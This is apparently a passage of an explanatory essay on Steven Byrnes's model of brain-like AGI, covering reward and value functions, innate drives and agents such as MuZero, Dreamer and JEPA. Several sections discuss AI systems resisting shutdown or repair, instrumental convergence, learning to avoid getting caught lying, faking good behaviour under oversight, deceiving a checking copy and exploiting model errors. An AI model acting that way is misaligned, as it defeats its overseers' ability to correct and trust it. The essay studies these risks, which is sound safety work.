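"Reward", "value" and "goal" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably when they talk about what an agent wants. On Byrnes's account, innate circuits produce the reward, and the value function is a learned forecast of future rewards. A goal is an outcome the agent plans to bring about.

Byrnes once wrote that an AI could go wrong because its value function "might be different from the reward function". Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that the two *should* be different. The right value function solves the Bellman equation for a given reward function and world model, so it adds up future rewards instead of copying the present one.

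Demski used a slide as an example. Suppose a child gets a reward at each moment equal to her height in metres above the ground. Near the top of the slide she gets 3 now, 1 at the next moment, and 0 from then on, so her position has a value of only 1. Another child, at the foot of a ladder, gets 0 now, 1 at the next moment, and then 3 at every moment she stays on the platform above. At γ = 0.9, her position has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 3 ÷ 0.1 = 28. A value function that matched the reward function would wrongly rank the first child's position higher.

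Byrnes accepted the correction, and *My AGI Threat Model* now compares the value function with the *sum* of the rewards. That still leaves plenty of room for the two to differ.

In the same discussion, he described putting on his shoes to go buy candy. At first, he puts them on because he pictures himself eating candy ten minutes later. Suppose the walk brings a reward of −1, the candy 5, and feeling sluggish afterwards −2. Ignoring discounting, the plan is worth 2. A reward function would give a separate number for each moment, while the value function gives their total, which should include the sluggishness even if he forgets to picture it.

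After many such trips, putting on the shoes acquires a stored value of its own, and he may reach for them without thinking about candy. If the shop closes for good, he may still reach for them a few times, like the model-free rat that kept running to the closed door. Similarly, Byrnes used to take out his phone to check Twitter, and eventually found himself taking it out with no idea why. Byrnes suspects that the brain has no built-in distinction between things people want for their own sake and those they want as a means to something else.

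To have a goal, an agent needs a concept of it. *My AGI Threat Model* points out that someone can't plan to bring about a pattern she has never thought of, even if she would enjoy it. But she can like the idea that the universe is infinite, even though no innate circuit can check whether it is. As her world model grows, she can want more things that evolution didn't provide for.

### Why an agent might or might not want reward itself

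Byrnes thinks an agent trained by rewards doesn't inevitably want rewards above all else, because the brain credits a reward to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. For example, someone who eats a delicious cake while thinking about the cake comes to want cake.

The brain can easily assign credit to the wrong thing. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett was once coming down with the flu while on a date, and she took the butterflies in her stomach as a sign that she was in love.

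To want reward itself, an agent must have a concept of reward and learn, through credit assignment, to value it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is sure that it would give him intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it because reading about a drug hardly trains his assessors. This is why addiction to cocaine comes from using it.

But an agent with a concept of reward has some reason to credit that concept for its rewards, because "I like it when there's a reward" fits every reward it has received. Most people want to feel good, and most also care about other things. An agent that cared only about the signal might *wirehead*, or trigger its own reward directly. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains through a wire, sometimes for 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink.

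Byrnes thinks a wireheading AI would be dangerous before it became as passive as someone in a drug haze, because it could foresee that people would turn it off or repair it, and would have a reason to stop them.

This makes the value function hard to get right. If it learns too little from the rewards, the agent's goals may be unrelated to what its designers intended. If it learns to predict the rewards perfectly in every situation, it will assign a high value to tampering with the reward signal. Keeping the reward signal out of the world model's inputs might help by slowing the agent in forming a concept of it, but a capable agent could still work out from its own behaviour that the signal exists.

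### What an engineer would have to write

An engineer who copied the cortex and striatum would have a system that could learn, but would still have to decide what to reward. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the possible innate drives into three groups.

| Kind of drive | Examples | Present in people? | What Byrnes expects in brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps attention to people and language | Yes | Developers will include them |
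| Other human drives | Kindness, guilt, hunger, fear of spiders | Usually | Absent unless someone works out how they operate and persuades developers to add them |
| Drives no animal has | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Developers will include them |

He expects the default result to be an AI with non-human and dangerous motives. His argument depends on several premises.

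Byrnes argues that a mind can be highly intelligent without ordinary human kindness. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand people well and carry out elaborate plans. They show that a person can understand ethics without being motivated by it. But Byrnes thinks they still have some social instincts, so they can't show that general intelligence is possible without any.

He also expects developers to take the easiest route. Nobody knows how the brain produces kindness, and developers may put off working that out if they can build a capable system without it. A reward for raising a bank balance takes only a few lines of code. It would work well while the AI could think only of ordinary ways to earn money, but a more capable AI might borrow the money or break into the bank's computers.

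Such an AI would also have a reason to resist its developers. It is more likely to get whatever it wants if it stays switched on, keeps its current goals and gains resources. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, and it doesn't require a built-in drive for survival or power.

The rewards an AI has received can't fully determine what it learns to want. If its developers punish it for every lie they catch, it may learn not to lie or not to get caught, and both lessons fit its past rewards equally well. Motives can also conflict. Someone who likes candy but also wants to be healthy may throw out all her candy when she isn't hungry so that she can't eat it later. An AI that could edit its own code might permanently remove one of its conflicting motives, and its developers might not be able to predict which one would remain.

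Even a drive that makes an AI more capable can cause trouble. An AI needs curiosity to learn about the world, but a curious AI might come to care more about endless maths problems than about anything people want from it.

The premise about developers seems the weakest. *My AGI Threat Model* concedes that AIs with badly wrong goals would be unsuitable for consumer products, so companies would have a strong reason to work on the problem. Byrnes expects them to proceed by trial and error. Trial and error could fix failures that developers can see, but it would be much less reliable with an AI that behaved well because it understood that bad behaviour would get it shut down.

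Brain-like designs might make part of the problem easier. If an AI had a separate assessor for each drive, its developers could see which drive made a plan attractive. Suppose plan A scores 0.8 for curiosity and 0.1 for helpfulness, while plan B scores 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, A wins 0.9 to 0.8. If the developers double the weight on helpfulness, B wins 1.4 to 1.0, without retraining. Nausea has a similar effect on people when it makes even the idea of cake unappealing. Byrnes likes this feature, but the scores could reflect only what the assessors had learned to predict, and a plan could be dangerous in a way that none of them measured.

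### A map on a table

Jeff Hawkins, a technologist and brain researcher, divides the brain in much the same way as Byrnes but thinks a cortex-like AI would be safe. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes paraphrases him as comparing the cortex to a map sitting on a table. Greed and the urge to survive come from what Hawkins calls the "old brain", which he doesn't plan to copy.

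Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a model of the world, like a map, has no goals of its own. But Hawkins also expects people to build complete AIs, which will need something to motivate them, so Byrnes objects that the model and the motivation have to be safe together. He also finds it inconsistent for Hawkins to say that the cortex has no goals and yet describe it as the part of us that hopes for a better future while the old brain holds us back.

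An AI with only a world model would avoid the reward problem, so Hawkins's idea may still be useful. In an online exchange with Byrnes, a reader suggested using such a model to simulate an AI's plans and reject dangerous ones. Byrnes replied that nobody would know how to read it. He imagined a model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, and an AI that revised it five times a second. People couldn't check each plan without slowing the AI down enormously, and rivals who skipped the checks would gain an advantage. This is a serious practical objection, but it would be much weaker if researchers learned to interpret world models automatically.

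Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, doubts that "artificial general intelligence" is a useful idea. He argued for specialisation in a podcast interview, saying that folding proteins, directing traffic and running a chemical factory take very different kinds of expertise, so it is odd to imagine one system that can do everything. Byrnes replies that a general AI wouldn't have to start out with all these skills. A capable person who needs to fold a protein can find a program that does it, or learn enough to write one, and working out what to build takes much the same skill for each task.

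That answers the objection to generality, but it doesn't show that a general AI would have dangerous motives. Richards also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. Byrnes agrees that misuse is serious and says both problems could be real. They agree more about the brain, since Byrnes understands Richards to believe that the cortex runs a learning algorithm that minimises some kind of error. Byrnes would like Richards to study the innate signals that train it.

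### Motives learned from human writing

The objection most relevant to current AI is that systems trained on human writing may already have human-like motives. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) opens with an imaginary optimist who asks Byrnes why he ignores the evidence from humans and large language models, neither of which is usually ruthless.

Byrnes's explanation for humans is their social instincts, which an AI that copied only the brain's learning parts would lack. Language models are a harder case for him. They have no hypothalamus either, but they pick up human ways of responding by learning to predict what people write, without anyone writing a reward function for kindness. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that further reinforcement learning could turn such a model into a capable planner that keeps these human-like goals.

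Byrnes doesn't expect language models with added reinforcement learning to reach superintelligence, or to be safe if they did. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) still sees good reasons to expect a superintelligent AI to be scheming and ruthless unless someone finds a new technical solution first. Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's theory of the brain may have little to contribute to AI safety if language models can become generally intelligent without continual learning or a separate world model.

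Much depends on how much of a system's ability comes from imitating people and how much comes from rewards for getting results. The same reader notes that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which weakens the case for treating language models as pure imitators. A model might keep its human-like motives through this training, or it might keep only the polite manner while learning to pursue whatever earns reward. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, then giving each copy a task on which it could score higher by deceiving someone who could not find out.

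## AI systems built from the same parts

Engineers already have agents with a world model, a value function and a source of reward. Byrnes thinks almost any machine-learning program can be divided much as he divides the brain. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network would belong to the Learning Subsystem, and the ordinary code that checks for checkmate would belong to the Steering Subsystem.

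AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, but its programmers had to give it the rules. Animals have to learn what their actions do, so programs that learn their own model are a better comparison.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that is not given the rules of the games it plays. A neural network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. MuZero uses the hidden state to estimate the value of the position and which actions look promising. Given a hidden state and an imagined action, it also predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. By repeating this prediction for a series of imagined actions, it can follow a line of play it has never seen.

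In board games, MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a promising path through the tree of imagined moves, adds a position at the end, and uses that position's estimated value to revise the estimates along the path. Suppose the network initially gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the simulations show that the first move leads to bad positions. The search might then use 200 simulations on the first move, 560 on the second and 40 on the third. MuZero chooses among the moves according to their shares of the simulations, which are 25%, 70% and 5%. Training also shifts the network's initial probabilities toward these shares, so later searches start from better estimates.

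The value estimate learns from what happens afterwards. In Atari video games, its target is

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here *u* is the reward at each step, and ν (nu) is the search's estimate of the value of the position *n* steps later. With γ = 0.9 and *n* = 3, rewards of 0, 0 and 5 followed by a position worth 10 give a target of 4.05 + 7.29 = 11.34. This is temporal-difference learning over several steps.

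MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. It beat the best earlier model-free program on 42 of them.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a model-free version of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man. It learned more slowly than the ordinary version and ended with a much lower score. But once the ordinary version was trained, it could play Atari games well without searching, using only the network's first guess. The network had learned to choose good moves from the results of earlier searches, much as Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might train a model-free actor in the brain. Longer searches improved play a great deal in Go but only slightly in Atari, where the gains stopped at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was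 less accurate.

Unlike an animal's model, MuZero's has to predict only rewards, values and good moves, so its hidden state can leave out everything else about the game. This saves computation but would be a handicap in Tolman and Honzik's maze. The rats learned where the passages led even without food, but training would do almost nothing to teach MuZero the layout if there were no food to predict.

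### Dreamer

Dreamer would do better in that maze, because it learns mostly from what it sees. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version. A network compresses each image into a short code. The world model combines this code with its memory of earlier images and actions, and predicts the next code, the reward, and whether the episode will end. It also has to reconstruct the image from the code, which stops the code from leaving out too much.

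An actor and a critic then train inside the model. Each run starts from a remembered moment and lasts 16 imagined steps. Dreamer plays the video game Minecraft at 20 steps per second, so a run covers 0.8 seconds of play. The critic estimates the value of all later rewards, including those many minutes away. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps ahead still counts for about 5% of its full value.

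When Dreamer acts, it uses the actor's first choice without looking ahead. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as doing the planning during training. If an experimenter closed a door in the maze, a rat that worked like Dreamer would have to update its model and then practise in imagination before it changed its route. In one theory, a resting rat similarly uses replay to correct its stored values.

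Dreamer used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and outperformed many specialised programs. Its best-known success was finding diamonds in Minecraft, which requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, including tools that the player must make before mining deeper. Hafner and colleagues simplified the controls for breaking blocks but gave the agents no human examples, and every agent they trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps.

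They also tested which feedback Dreamer relied on. In one version, rewards and values could no longer shape the codes, and in another, the images couldn't. Dreamer depended mostly on the images. This shows that prediction can supply most of the feedback in a working agent, though it doesn't show how the cortex learns.

### Learning from recordings

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it practised in play simulated by its own world model.

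The recordings included the players' mouse and keyboard actions, but Dreamer 4 needed surprisingly few of them. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions improved at least 85% as much as they did with all the actions. In another test, it had actions from the game's ordinary world but only video from two others, full of lava and black towers. Its predictions for those two worlds still improved at least 76% as much as they did with all the actions. A model that has watched a lot of video may therefore need only a small amount of action data to learn what actions do.

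Hafner and colleagues also had to keep the model's predictions from being biased toward success. They arranged the network so that the agent's current task can influence its choice of action but can't directly influence its predictions. They also didn't train those predictions on the extra clips of successful play that they used to teach the actor, since the model might then have predicted success too often. Byrnes expects the same kind of solution in the brain. The engineers' choice makes his argument more convincing, although evolution could have found a different solution.

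In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, Google's language and vision model, and trained to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11%. Gemma 3 was trained with far more computing power and data, so learning to predict video was evidently good preparation for this game.

The agent still needed human help to get diamonds. It followed a fixed list of prompts that specified which item to pursue next, so it didn't have to break the project into steps itself. Its model's memory also covered only the last 9.6 seconds, so the agent could lose track of something that had been out of view for longer.

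Another weakness of imagined practice is that the model's errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an 85% chance of getting 16 steps in a row right, but only a 37% chance of getting 100 right. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that such errors can bias an agent's decisions. An actor may even learn to exploit a mistake in the model, choosing actions for rewards that the model predicts but the real environment doesn't give.

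One remedy is to keep correcting the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, in which a robot's policy practises inside a video model, which then trains on the policy's new behaviour. Without these updates, the model would fail most often in the situations that the improved policy had started to reach. *Imagine-RL* (2026) saves compute by leaving the large robot policy unchanged and training a small actor to steer it. The training uses a world model that predicts what the robot will see and the forces it will measure.

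### LeCun's design

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a fuller architecture in 2022. Its world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores them, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The cost module has a fixed part, which acts as innate drives, and a trainable part, which predicts future costs. These two parts correspond quite closely to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem and value function.

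LeCun wants the world model to avoid predicting every detail. A car's camera may show thousands of leaves moving in the wind, and a model that predicts pixels will use a lot of computation on them. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, turns both the present and the future scene into short codes and predicts one code from the other. The network can make its predictions perfect by giving every scene the same code, but the predictions would then be useless. According to *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), one way to prevent this is to add a training term that keeps the codes informative.

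A robot can plan with such a model by comparing codes. Suppose the code for a picture of the goal is (1, 0). The robot predicts that plan A will lead to (0.8, 0.1) and plan B to (0.3, 0.4). The squared distances from the goal are 0.05 and 0.65, so it chooses A. Planning with short codes is also faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the robot-planning system V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to choose an action, while a planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 15 million adjustable weights, that learns directly from pixels and can plan up to 48 times faster than some larger world models.

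LeCun also wanted several levels of prediction. *VJEPA* (2026) explains that each level would work on its own timescale. A traveller might plan a trip to Paris at one level and her next hand movement at another. *AD-E2E-JEPA* cites a 2026 study that demonstrates the potential of this kind of planning. *LeWAM* (2026) models actions and the world together and includes a physical deployment.

By late 2026, researchers had built working versions of the world model and simple planners to go with it. They had made less progress on the cost module. In these systems a person usually supplies the goal, often as a picture, and the distance to it serves as the cost. That's enough to move a cup across a table, but it leaves out most of what Byrnes hypothesizes about motivation.

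### What language models do differently

A large language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of mostly human text. Developers then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Some of these methods use a critic, which learns to estimate value. Others replace that estimate with the average score of several answers the model gives to the same question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two correct answers more likely and the other two less likely.

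| | MuZero | Dreamer | Large language model | Brain, on Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly trains its predictions | Rewards, values and good moves | What it sees | Human text | What it senses |
| Separate estimate of value | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| When it looks ahead | Before each move | During training | Mostly when it writes out its reasoning | At least sometimes when choosing |
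| Whether its weights change in use | They can | They can | Usually not | Yes, constantly |

A language model may have a world model even if no part of it is labelled as one. MuZero was not given the rule for how a knight moves, but it learned what it needed because good predictions depended on it. Similarly, a language model predicting the next move in the written record of a chess game will do better if it keeps track of the pieces.

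In everyday use, these models can predict the results of actions that nobody has taken. If asked what will happen to a full glass when someone pulls away the tablecloth, a model will give a sensible answer. It may just have read about tablecloths, so a better test would use an unfamiliar combination of objects or examine the activity inside the network. If some pattern of activity represents a knight's position on a chessboard, changing that pattern should change the probabilities the model assigns to different moves. Such a change would show that the network represents the position and uses it. The network's model of the world might still have gaps, and it might not represent the effects of the network's own actions very well.

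Planning is harder to identify. A language model can write out several approaches to a problem, notice that one fails, and try another, which is a form of search. It may also choose well without writing anything down, but a good choice isn't evidence that it searched at that moment. MuZero's first guesses were good because past searches had trained them, and a language model's first guesses come from text by people who had often done the planning already. To detect planning inside the network, researchers have to find a representation of a later step, change it, and see whether the earlier steps change to fit. Finding this kind of planning within a sentence wouldn't show that the model can plan a year's work.

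### How much experience?

Brains clearly learn some tasks from far less experience than machines do, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts as experience.

| Learner | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | 20 billion frames, or over 10 years of play | Median of 2,041% of human score |
| MuZero, data-efficient version | 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days | Median of 731% |
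| Mixture-of-World Models, Atari | About 2 hours per game | 110.4% |
| Third version of Dreamer, Minecraft | Up to 100 million steps, or 58 days | Every agent found a diamond |
| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | 2,541 hours of recordings, or 106 days | Diamond in 0.7% of games |

The two-hour result comes from a benchmark called Atari 100k. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player in this comparison gets the same limited time to learn each game. A score of 110.4% therefore suggests that a machine can match a person with equal practice. But the score is an average across games, and an agent that scored 200% on one game and 20% on another would also average 110%. An earlier world-model program, STORM, scored higher, at 114.2%, when the researchers reran it.

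Experienced Minecraft players find a diamond in about 20 minutes, but this isn't comparable to Dreamer's 58 days because the players had already learned the game. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needed only about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. But the whole training run also took nine days on one graphics processor, so that figure may refer to computer time.

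A person who has never played Minecraft already knows that trees stay put and that people can fall into holes. By the age of twenty, she has been awake for about 117,000 hours. Dreamer 4's recordings amount to about 2% of that, so by this count it had less experience than she did. It also learned only one game, badly by comparison, while she learned to talk, cook and get along with her family.

The gap looks largest for language. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million by the age of twenty. Developers train the largest language models on trillions of words, which is thousands of times as many. The figure of 20,000 is a guess, but even 100,000 words a day wouldn't close the gap. But people can also see and touch the things others are talking about, and a model can answer questions about far more subjects than one person can, so we can't say how much of the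 gap comes from a better learning algorithm in the brain.

AI systems also continue to learn more from the same amount of experience. Hafner and colleagues found that larger versions of Dreamer scored higher and needed less practice on two sets of tasks. The brain has very many synapses, so its size might explain part of its apparent efficiency.

### Learning after the training ends

A person who meets someone called Fred can greet him by name a minute later, and may still remember him in twenty years. A language model can use a name from earlier in a conversation because the conversation is part of its input. But the conversation normally doesn't change the model's weights, so the name won't be available in the next one unless another program has saved a note about Fred.

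A network with fixed weights can still learn some things. Wang and colleagues' frozen network learned new problems through its activity alone, and language models similarly pick up new rules from examples in their input. The brain seems to use temporary activity this way too, and remembering Fred for one minute may not require any lasting change to a synapse.

Byrnes thinks lasting change, which he calls *continual learning*, is essential. An economist who believes that higher prices reduce demand might read that minimum wages often don't reduce employment. She then has to find a subtler theory that fits both facts, and can build on it for the rest of her career. A language model might reconcile the same facts during training by changing its weights, or during use by changing its activity. Byrnes considers this a disadvantage because developers have to make two different processes solve the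 same problem.

Some AI systems already learn continually. DreamerV3 trains its world model, critic and actor while it collects experience. It also stores old experiences and trains on them again, which helps stop new learning from overwriting old. This is harder to do in a system that has as much knowledge as a language model and has to work on something different every day.

Continual learning would also make an AI harder to trust, because its goals could change after testing. A new president who sincerely wants to avoid corruption can't guarantee that she still will in six months. She can give an honest accountant access to her bank records, but her later self may find a way to evade his checks. Developers could likewise keep a copy of an AI from the day it passed their tests, and let that copy veto the later version's decisions. But the later version might learn to deceive the copy, or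 might have improved so much that the copy's vetoes only blocked good decisions.

### Running a company alone

Byrnes's strongest claim about language models is that today's come nowhere near being able to carry out a long project on their own. His example, in the 2026 revision of his series, is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. If people were like today's language models, he argues, we could do pieces of the work, but some other intelligent being would have to keep assigning us the next task.

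The example is a little unfair as a test of intelligence, because hardly any humans have built such a company either. Moving to a foreign city, learning the language and making a living there would be a better test, because millions of people have done it. The kind of project also matters. Language models can program for long stretches with little help, but a programmer can often run a test and find out within seconds whether a change worked. The head of a company may not find out for a year that she hired the wrong person, and by then she has made hundreds of other decisions that could explain the poor results.

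If language models do fail at such projects, it might be because they don't retain what happened last month, or because nobody has trained them on projects that take years. Failure alone wouldn't show that they need a brain-like value function or world model. The agents in the table that have more of the brain's supposed parts aren't better at running projects. Dreamer 4 has a world model, a critic and an actor, and it still needed a list of instructions that included making a pickaxe. Its win over the agent built on Gemma 3 is evidence that world models help in Minecraft, but nobody has given a Dreamer-like agent the knowledge and computing power of a leading language model and compared the two on ordinary work.

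Byrnes cares most about whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar subject as it goes along. Byrnes points out that it is hard to name a task that tests this, because the AI may already know how to do any task one names. Researchers could invent a subject, such as a card game with a thousand pages of odd rules and no written strategy. They could let one copy of a language model change its weights as it played, let another only keep notes, and see which was still improving after a month. If the notes worked just as well, a language model running a company might need a good system for storing and finding its notes more than a synthetic cortex.

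## Which brain findings would make AI more capable

A *capabilities-relevant finding* is a result that would help someone build a more capable AI system sooner. To qualify, a result normally has to meet three conditions: someone can state it as an algorithm, machine learning has no equivalent, and the lack of one is what holds AI systems back. If a language model with good notes can run a company, for example, a discovery about how the brain keeps learning would fail the third condition and hardly help engineers.

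Most findings about the brain fail at least one of these. The atlases of mouse cell types list thousands of clusters but don't describe an algorithm. The dopamine error is easy to program, but AI researchers already had temporal-difference learning. The rule that attracts sodium-starved rats to a salty lever is also easy to program, and few AI systems have anything like it, but no robot is failing for lack of such a rule.

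It's hard to tell in advance what is holding AI back. An engineer can test whether a new part helps by building two systems with the same data and computing power, only one of which has that part. Until then people have to guess, and their guesses differ widely.

| Part | What a useful finding would explain | What machine learning already has | Does the gap hold AI back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model learning | How the cortex keeps learning for decades without losing what it knows | Prediction of the next word, image or sensation | Quite possibly |
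| Value estimation | How the brain judges a plan that will take years | Critics, including some with many values or discount rates | Probably not on short tasks |
| Update rule and credit assignment | How each synapse gets its share of the credit or blame | Temporal-difference learning and backpropagation | Unclear, since the brain's rule may be no better |
| Planning | How the brain decides what to think about next | Tree search, imagined practice and written reasoning | Perhaps on long projects |
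| Reward function | Which innate signals train which areas, and at what age | Scores, human ratings and simple curiosity bonuses | Byrnes and Marblestone disagree |

The brain's world model may also differ from AI in what it can predict. In December 2025, Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that each area of the cortex might be able to predict any of its inputs from any of the others. A language model's basic task is to predict what comes next. With ten inputs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which ones are missing, and a network trained with one set missing may do badly with another. Patel asked why engineers couldn't train a network on many different sets of missing inputs, and Marblestone said that might be the way to do it. If so, existing machine learning methods already provide most of what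 this kind of prediction requires.

Language models lack a value function partly because their developers chose not to use one. Marblestone finds it "kind of crazy" that the models do so well without it, though he recognises that developers are choosing methods that run well on their hardware. Developers already know how to add a value function, so to tell them something new, a neuroscientist would have to find something like how a person judges, partway through a five-year project, whether it is going well.

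Credit assignment is a better candidate. Suppose a chess player thinks of six moves that should win a piece, and they do. A simple temporal-difference learner would pass the credit back by one move per game, so the first move would get none until the sixth game. Byrnes suggests that the player has an idea of the whole sequence, which is still active when the sequence succeeds and so gets credit at once. Its component ideas get credit too, so she becomes more likely to try similar sequences in other positions.

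Byrnes said he hadn't thought about this much. AI has a crude substitute. Patel notes that when a language model solves a maths problem in training, the update strengthens every step of the answer. The update also reaches the first step immediately, but it rewards useless steps along with good ones. An algorithm that picked out the ideas responsible for a success could be very valuable.

### The recipe and the trained model

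Byrnes uses a story about aliens to explain which kind of brain research would reveal such algorithms. The aliens drop a trained image classifier into a world without machine learning, and scientists try to find out how it works. Ninety percent of them study its parts. They find one that detects corners and another that detects red circles on green backgrounds, and they never run out of things to discover.

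The remaining tenth work out that the aliens made the classifier by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, in this case on labelled pictures. These scientists study how to choose the starting weights and how large each adjustment should be. They still have a lot to learn, but they can foresee finishing.

Both groups are right about the classifier, but the people who know the training recipe can also build a new one for X-rays. A catalogue of corner detectors would be little help with that. Byrnes thinks a study of which regions an adult brain uses to understand a sentence mostly adds to the catalogue. He admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because innate wiring gives brain areas some specialisation from the start.

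Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, applies the same distinction to connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. A map of the cortex mainly records what the cortex has learned and gives only indirect evidence about how it learns. He therefore expects better maps to help only slightly with understanding the cortex's learning algorithm.

The distinction isn't always clear, because a trained model can contain a learning algorithm, as Wang and colleagues' frozen network did. Someone who extracted that algorithm could program it directly.

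### "Years but not decades"

Byrnes once guessed that if a scientist discovered the exact algorithm of one part of the neocortex, superhuman AI would be "years but not decades" away. He made the guess in a reply to a reader, when he still wrote about the brain in his free time, and said it was "not based on terribly much".

He gave two reasons for it. People who lose part of the brain early in childhood can sometimes manage with other parts, and researchers could look up many of the differences between areas in textbooks on brain development. The evidence from injuries is weak because, as Makin and Krakauer argue, the surviving tissue may already have been able to do some of what the lost part did.

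The guess depends mostly on cortical uniformity. If every area runs a version of the same algorithm, a scientist who understands one area already understands most of how the others work. If the areas are deeply different, researchers have to start again each time. Assuming each area took a team three years, the 180 areas on the map that Byrnes accepts would then take 540 team-years, instead of three plus some adjustments. The reader had spent about 90 minutes checking what neuroscientists think of uniformity, found that it was fairly controversial, and asked Byrnes, who didn't know why.

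In the 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, Byrnes still expects that once people have the full algorithm, it will take only a couple of years to implement, speed up and train a brain-like AI. He estimates that the whole process, including the discoveries, will take 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be more or less than that.

### Marblestone's case for training signals

Byrnes calls the brain's learning algorithms the "secret sauce" of human intelligence, but the summary of Marblestone's interview uses the same phrase for the brain's reward functions.

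In Asterisk, Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the architectures and learning rules but have barely explored the signals, preferring ones with a simple mathematical form, such as how well a model predicted the next word. In 2016 he proposed that the brain uses many cost functions, and he suspects that they switch on at different ages. A baby might first get a reward for looking at faces and later for copying the sounds people make, so that the rewards form a curriculum.

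The genome has room for this. Patel imagined a reward function as a thousand lines of computer code. At 80 characters a line, that is 80,000 bytes, or about 0.01% of the genome. Real circuits would take more space because the genome has to specify which cells connect to which, but it could still hold a great many of them.

If Marblestone is right, research on the hypothalamus and brainstem could make AI more capable as well as safer. These two effects are hard to separate in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey he co-wrote. It looks for ways neuroscience could make AI safer, and favors those that don't drastically increase AI's capabilities. One proposal is to infer the brain's *loss functions*, another name for cost functions, as a way to specify how AI should behave. By Marblestone's argument, an engineer could use the same result to make an AI learn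 from less data.

Byrnes agrees that a capable AI needs a few innate drives, such as curiosity, and perhaps signals that help set up the learning parts. But he thinks all of these may be easy to supply. For example, it is trivial with current tools to make a program that recognises human speech well enough to reward an AI for listening to it. He thinks a competent researcher might get the whole set right in a couple of tries, though he allows that it could be very hard.

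He finds it hard to believe that general intelligence requires any particular social instinct. Besides sociopaths, he points to people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. Their social drives differ greatly, but they all have general intelligence.

These cases are good evidence that no single set of social drives is essential. They are weaker evidence that such drives don't help, because all these people grew up among others who taught them. Patel suggested that social learning gave early humans more use for a large cortex. A child who listens to an elder, for example, can learn to make a spear without working it out herself.

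A language model gets the elders' words without needing a drive to listen, because its developers supply trillions of words. Copying human social rewards might therefore help a language model less than a robot that has to learn from the people around it. Marblestone calls his view a "personal hunch". Researchers could test it by giving two robots the same learning algorithm and the same number of hours with people, but adding brain-inspired rewards to only one.

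### Curiosity

Curiosity is the clearest case of a drive that improves learning. Byrnes's example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which reinforcement learning agents failed at for years because a player has to do many things right before scoring at all. If a game requires 20 correct moves in a row and offers four choices each time, an agent that moves at random has about one chance in a trillion of getting through, and it has no reward to learn from until it does.

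One way to make an agent curious is to add a bonus for being surprised:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r + \beta e$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *e* is the world model's error in predicting what the agent will see next, and β (beta) sets the size of the bonus. If β is 0.5 and the agent enters a new room where the error is 0.8, it gets a bonus of 0.4. After several visits, the error is down to 0.1 and the bonus to 0.05, so the agent can earn more by looking for another room. It learns its way around even though it hasn't earned any ordinary reward.

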